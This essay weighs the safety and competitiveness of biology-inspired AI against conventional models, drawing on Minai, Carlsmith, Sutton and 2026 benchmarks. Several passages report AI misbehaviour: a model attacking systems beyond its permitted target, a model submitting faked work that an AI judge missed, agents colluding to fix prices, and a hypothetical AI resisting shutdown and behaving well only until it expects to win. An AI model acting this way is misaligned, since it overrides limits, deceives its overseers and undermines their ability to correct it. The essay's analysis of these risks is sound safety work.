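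Minai argues that the attributes that make an agent safe (obedience, honesty and transparency) conflict with those that make it useful (autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning). He says even a robot waiter would need all of the useful attributes, because it would keep meeting situations that nobody had planned for. But an agent that can invent plans can also use that ability to deceive, and if it never stops learning, it can lose its good behaviour. He also says that self-preservation underlies any intelligent agent's drives, and calls kill switches for such agents "both counterproductive and futile".

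Minai is probably right that perfection is out of reach, but the conflict is less general than he suggests. A robot waiter needs an aversion to damage during its shift so that it avoids falling down the stairs, but it doesn't need to object when the manager switches it off at closing time. Minai expects future agents to be small and independent, with millions or billions of them loose in the world. Kill switches would be hard to use on such agents, which is a reason not to build them that way.

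"Almost always" is also a weak standard for machines that exist in large numbers. If a million agents each make 100 decisions a day and 99.99% of these are acceptable, they still make 10,000 unacceptable decisions every day. Society copes with badly behaved people partly because one person can usually do only limited harm, and because others of similar ability can stop them. Minai accepts that these safeguards could fail, and that people may have no more influence over much cleverer machines than chimpanzees have over people.

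Minai's most practical proposal is to teach values from the beginning of training, in stages, so that each lesson matches what the system can do at the time. Developers normally train a model on vast amounts of data first and teach it acceptable behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Developers could test his proposal by training two otherwise identical models, one with values taught throughout and one with values added at the end, then counting how many bad examples it takes to undo that teaching in each. If Minai is right, the first model should need many more. However, it might also be harder to fix if its developers had taught it the wrong values.

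### What genes can and cannot make brains do

For hundreds of millions of years, genes have built brains that mostly behave in ways that spread those genes. Genes are slow and simple, with no foresight and no way to intervene from moment to moment, yet they have steered something fast and clever. This looks like an encouraging precedent for people who hope to steer machines cleverer than themselves.

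Genes guide animals towards reproduction indirectly. An animal cannot learn whom to mate with from the number of its grandchildren, because that information arrives too late or not at all. Instead, it inherits preferences that led its ancestors to suitable mates, along with separate drives for food, safety and the care of young. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement in 1991. Their creatures lived among predators, food and obstacles, and received no rewards from their world. Each creature inherited one network that judged whether its situation was good or bad, and a second that learned to act on those judgements. A creature with bad judgement could therefore learn to get better at running towards predators. Over many generations, selection favoured creatures whose judgements helped them survive.

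Real evolution worked by the same kind of trial and error, with countless deaths and extinctions along the way. Today's animals descend from the successes, so the method looks more reliable than it was. Evolution uses trial and error even on easy problems, so its many failures do not show that the problem is hard for an engineer. But an engineer who had to rely on trial and error could not safely allow many failures with a powerful AI.

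Humans have also escaped much of this steering. The desire for sex reliably produced children until contraception separated the two, and people in many countries now have too few children to replace themselves. The taste for sugar and fat that once led people to nourishing food now leads them to ice cream. In each case the drive stayed the same and technology gave people a new way to satisfy it. The cells of a person who uses contraception work together as well as anyone's, so part-whole alignment is intact even though the person's genes are not passed on.

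AI developers have some advantages over evolution. Carlsmith points out in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025) that evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept. A language model learns from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are, so training can tie the model's motives to those concepts. Developers can also run tests in advance. Carlsmith thinks a good tester could have discovered, long before contraception, that people did not value reproduction for its own sake.

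A system modelled only on cells would lack the first of these advantages. The automaton that grows a lizard has no concept of a person or of what a person would endorse. The designers of a cell-based system would have to supply such concepts by training it on human language or by connecting it to a model that had learned them. Its alignment would then depend heavily on the conventional part.

### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

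Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives AI a messy set of strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI with these drives would remake the world into something worthless to people. Carlsmith, who replied shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself, accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that this makes disaster certain.

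His reply depends on what people want the AI to do. A "sovereign" AI would reshape the future as it saw fit and accept no correction, so its values would have to be almost exactly right. A "corrigible" AI follows instructions and lets people correct it or shut it down. It only needs to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets, which leaves more room for error.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI might, for example, refuse to state a falsehood but be willing to mislead people by staying silent. That would be a real fault, but it would not lead the AI to seize power. Similarly, a program can sort photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is odd. The oddity matters much more if someone asks for the most catlike image possible,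 because that search will find any place where the program's concept differs from the human one.

So Carlsmith would like an AI's safety to rest more on motives about actions, such as a refusal to deceive, than on motives about outcomes. He sees several ways this could fail. If a rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, as in the greenhouse. If a rule has unlimited weight, the AI could become useless, since it might refuse to say anything that had any chance of being false. And an AI that is still motivated to bring about a forbidden outcome may look for the nearest route that the rules don't block.

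Designs modelled on cells are poorly suited to limits on how a goal is reached. A setpoint specifies an outcome, and competency is skill at finding another route to it. An engineer who forbade one means of reaching a target would be relying on the system not to work around the ban, even though its parts are best at finding other routes.

Carlsmith also separates four things that determine whether an AI will "go rogue", meaning that it seizes power or resists correction. Building in a drive for self-maintenance would affect most of them:

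| What matters | Meaning | Likely effect of a drive for self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | How much the AI wants the power it could gain | Higher, because survival has no end date |
| Satisfaction | How content it is with the best permitted option | Lower whenever that option is shutdown |
| Inhibition | How strongly it objects to the forbidden act itself | None, so designers have to add it |
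| Fear of failure | How much it wants to avoid a failed attempt | Higher, because failure could mean deletion |

The last row is a problem for testers, because a weak system that feared deletion might behave well only until it expected to win.

A more humanlike system would be easier for people to predict, and Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats human moral instincts as a possible starting point. But people resist being killed or brainwashed, even by those who share most of their values, so a faithful copy of human motives would not be corrigible. Carlsmith also considers whether advanced minds in general tend to want to act independently. He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict, and calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives in machines smarter than people.

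Bodies do offer one better model, because they have ways to stop growth as well as targets to grow toward. Healthy cells stop dividing when they are crowded, even if they have food and there is space elsewhere. Researchers could try training a neural cellular automaton to repair damage but stop growing whenever it receives a particular signal. They could then test it on new shapes and kinds of damage to see whether it still stops at the signal or starts repairing the signal's effects as if they were damage.

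## Can such systems compete with today's leading AI?

Teaching an automaton to stop at a signal would help people only if developers then used similar designs for important work. They probably won't if those designs perform much worse. Suppose a safer system finishes 20 of every 100 jobs a company gives it, and a riskier rival finishes 40. The company will be tempted to use the rival unless the law forbids it or accidents cost more than the extra work earns. The safer system might still be used for narrow jobs, such as controlling a pump, where predictable behaviour matters more than a wide range of skills.

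If a life-inspired system performed better than today's leading AI, companies would adopt it quickly, perhaps before anyone knew whether it would keep accepting correction as it became more capable.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known reason to expect life-inspired AI to lose comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019). He argues that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Building in what researchers know about a problem helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method with more computing power overtakes theirs. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition,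 statistical methods beat those that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The lesson depends on computation getting cheaper. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about elevenfold in seven years, since $2^{3.5} \approx 11$. A biological structure that helped a system as much as a tenfold increase in computation would lose its advantage in that time, unless it also helped the system use the extra computation.

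A small life-inspired system's poor performance today matters less than how quickly it improves as it grows. Suppose a conventional system scores 60 on a test and gains two points from each tenfold increase in computation, while a life-inspired one scores 20 and gains ten. The second would catch up after five such increases, or 100,000 times as much computation. If it gained only one point each time, it would never catch up. Measuring these gains for both kinds of system on the same task would be a better guide to their prospects than any single score.

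Neural cellular automata are at a disadvantage because cells in the standard version exchange signals only with their neighbours. Doubling a grid's width and height roughly doubles the steps a signal needs to cross it and quadruples the number of cells, so the total work grows about eightfold. The steps also have to happen one after another, whereas modern chips are fast because they do many calculations at once. Long-range connections, like those that Pio-Lopez and colleagues added, would reduce the problem.

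### Did evolution already do the search?

Defenders of life-inspired AI can reply that Sutton's warning is about human ideas, whereas the organisation of a body came from evolution. Evolution found it by trial and error, which is about as general as a search can be, and tested it on an enormous number of organisms over billions of years. Copying the result would let engineers benefit from computation that evolution has already done.

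This is a reasonable argument for trying biological designs, but evolution worked under different constraints. It had to build everything from cells that feed themselves, and it couldn't copy a trained brain into a new body, whereas developers can copy a trained model in minutes. Some features of bodies probably exist because of limits that computers don't have. Sutton would also object to copying evolution's designs, since he wants AI to make its own discoveries rather than start with ready-made ones. Engineers could partly address his objection by using a biological design as the starting point for a search that can discard it.

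Sutton's own examples are compatible with some structure borrowed from biology. He notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point in an image. Zador and colleagues trace convolution to studies of the visual cortex. It survived because it uses computation more efficiently without specifying what the network should look for. A neural cellular automaton also applies one small rule everywhere, so the bitter lesson doesn't rule it out. The lesson is a stronger argument against designs with many hand-made layers, each with a prescribed job.

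Biology might also contribute ways of learning instead of structure. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods", general procedures for discovering the details, and some of these have roots in neuroscience. Asterisk's essay on Steven Byrnes cites DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games, which drew on how the brain replays past experience and on dopamine signals that resemble errors in predicting reward. The essay argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that they have most left to learn from the brain about the signals that determine what a system learns.

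Songbirds show how elaborate such signals can be, because their brains change what counts as an error according to the situation. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without correcting it.

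A critic could say that a long list of innate rewards is just another kind of hand-built knowledge. But some hand-built knowledge may be unavoidable for alignment, because the bitter lesson is about how to make AI capable and doesn't address where an AI's goals should come from.

### What leading models can do

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, shows how far general methods have come. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

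Leading models are also getting better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project, which is to remodel a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone and produce realistic pictures of it. The projects take professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best agent met the professional standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and by July 2026 an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, met it on 16.1%. The tests didn't all use the same budgets and supporting software, so better models account for only part of the rise.

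Life-inspired systems have worked on far smaller problems than today's leading AI. Neural cellular automata have grown pictures of lizards and fish, recognised handwritten digits, controlled simple movements and processed some text, often with around 10,000 parameters. Early neural networks were tiny too, so the small scale doesn't make the underlying idea wrong. But these experiments can't give an engineer a working assistant today, and a result on an eight-by-eight flag is weak evidence about a system that could redesign a ring.

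### Do they lack the flexibility of living things?

Pezzulo and Levin ask why no artificial system solves problems as flexibly as living organisms do. ARC-AGI-3 is a good check on that premise because it puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out what to do as it goes along. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5. On 96% of the levels, the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline. OpenAI changed two settings in the software around the model, but says neither change was specific to this test.

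So conventional AI can now cope with some new situations. But a tadpole with an eye on its tail had to cope with a change to its own body, which takes a different kind of flexibility. A closer equivalent, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test, would be to delete some of a model's weights, or scramble the order in which it receives an image's pixels, and see whether it could recover without retraining.

Finding another route to a goal can also be dangerous, including in leading models. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack something outside the permitted target. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal from an automatic reviewer, even when it could have evaded the reviewer and had no other way to finish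 the task. A safe system needs to tell an obstacle it may work around from a refusal it must respect, and a conventional model has learned to do so, at least in these tests. OpenAI also found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes it harder to tell why the model held back.

Today's leading models perform less impressively on everyday office work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. Hong then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

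### Right once, or right every time?

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it matches experts at many tasks and falls well behind them at others. Mollick (2026) adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. That is mostly right, though simple errors still occur.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every variant six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from each variant's six would all be right, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. This is a strict standard. If a model gets one variant right five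 times out of six, the chance of drawing four correct answers is

$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop occurs because a small chance of error on each answer adds up over 16 answers. But the models are also brittle. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four variants and got the other three right every time. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers changed.

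The test doesn't show that people are more consistent. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development and at least three of four people had solved it, so the selection favoured people. Even then, individual people were right only 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, someone that accurate would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time ($0.908^{16} \approx 0.21$). Nobody gave the same person every variant four times, so the true figure is unknown.

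Vision accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Models miscount objects or misjudge positions, especially when one object partly hides another. More reasoning helps much less with vision than with other tasks. When the researchers turned down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on vision. Animals see well, so biology is a promising source of ideas for improving vision, but those ideas might well come from the eye and the brain rather than from competent cells.

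### Borrowing from biology a piece at a time

Developers can add one biological principle to a conventional system, such as a language model, without having to build an artificial body. However, it is easy to adopt a biological term without the principle it describes. Zador and colleagues, for example, say that the attention mechanism in transformers draws on the way the cortex gives its limited resources to the inputs that matter. According to Asterisk's essay, the transformer owes little to the brain. The essay is closer to the truth about how the mechanism works, because a standard transformer compares all the words it can attend to before assigning each one a weight. This calculation is useful, but it doesn't save effort the way an animal's selective attention does.

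Teams of language-model agents work more like living things. In the July tests on the Remote Labor Index, one agent did the work while a second played a demanding client. According to 新智元, the second agent opened the files, checked them against the client's instructions and sent the work back with a list of problems, repeating this until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The instructions act as a setpoint, and the repeated checks provide error correction. The working agent has competency in the full sense, because it can try a different method when the last one fails. But the system has only two levels, and the units inside each model have no goals of their own.

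Such a team can work only as well as it measures its errors. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the finished projects, the AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. An agent that checks another's work can miss the same things, so the team may accept work that only looks finished. Teams can also fail by colluding, as the price-fixing agents did.

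Continual learning would be a bigger change. Zador and colleagues point out that a doctor improves with every patient, while most AI systems stop learning when training ends. A program that reads medical scans well at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. Developers have found partial substitutes. For example, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work to find out why a previous fix failed. The notes work as memory without the biological mechanism, since the model's weights stay the same. This may be safer, because people can read and delete a note much more easily than a change spread across billions of weights.

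In a programme drawn up after a US National Science Foundation workshop in 2025, Zador and colleagues call for engineers to design a robot's body and controller together, just as animals' bodies and brains evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store and release energy, so the brain has less to control. They also suggest training robots in the order that infants learn: first predicting what they see, then predicting the effects of their own actions, and then experimenting to find out what causes what.

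These proposals borrow real biological principles, and engineers could test each principle by building the same robot with and without it. The proposals are mostly inspired by brains or bodies and don't require parts that pursue their own goals. Their success would show that biology is still useful to AI, but not that a multiscale competency architecture is.

### Energy and data

The clearest advantage of living things is efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. That is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, some 6,000 times what the brain uses in 20 years, before counting cooling and other equipment. The difference in data is larger. A child who heard ten million words a year would have heard 200 million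 by age 20, while Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion words and word fragments.

The comparison favors the brain in some ways because it leaves out the energy used during the brain's evolution and everything a child learns from sight and touch. Every person also has to learn from the beginning, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it. Divided among a million users, the training energy comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each, although running the model takes more.

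Imitating cells in software doesn't provide this efficiency. The lizard automaton that Masumori and colleagues trained has 5,184 cells, each of which runs a network with about 8,000 parameters at almost every step. Growing one small picture of a lizard in 50 steps therefore takes around two billion multiplications.

The energy savings are more likely to come from hardware that works only when something changes. An ordinary camera with a million pixels that takes 100 pictures a second records 100 million values every second, even when it is pointed at a blank wall. Zador and colleagues favour sensors that, more like a retina, send a signal only when a pixel's brightness changes. If 1% of the pixels changed between one picture and the next, such a sensor would send a million signals a second. A chip that gave each artificial cell its own small processor might save energy in a similar way, by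 letting cells stay idle when their neighbours aren't changing. But the lizard's repairs seem to depend on its cells' constant small adjustments, so engineers would have to find out how much the cells can idle before the system stops repairing itself.
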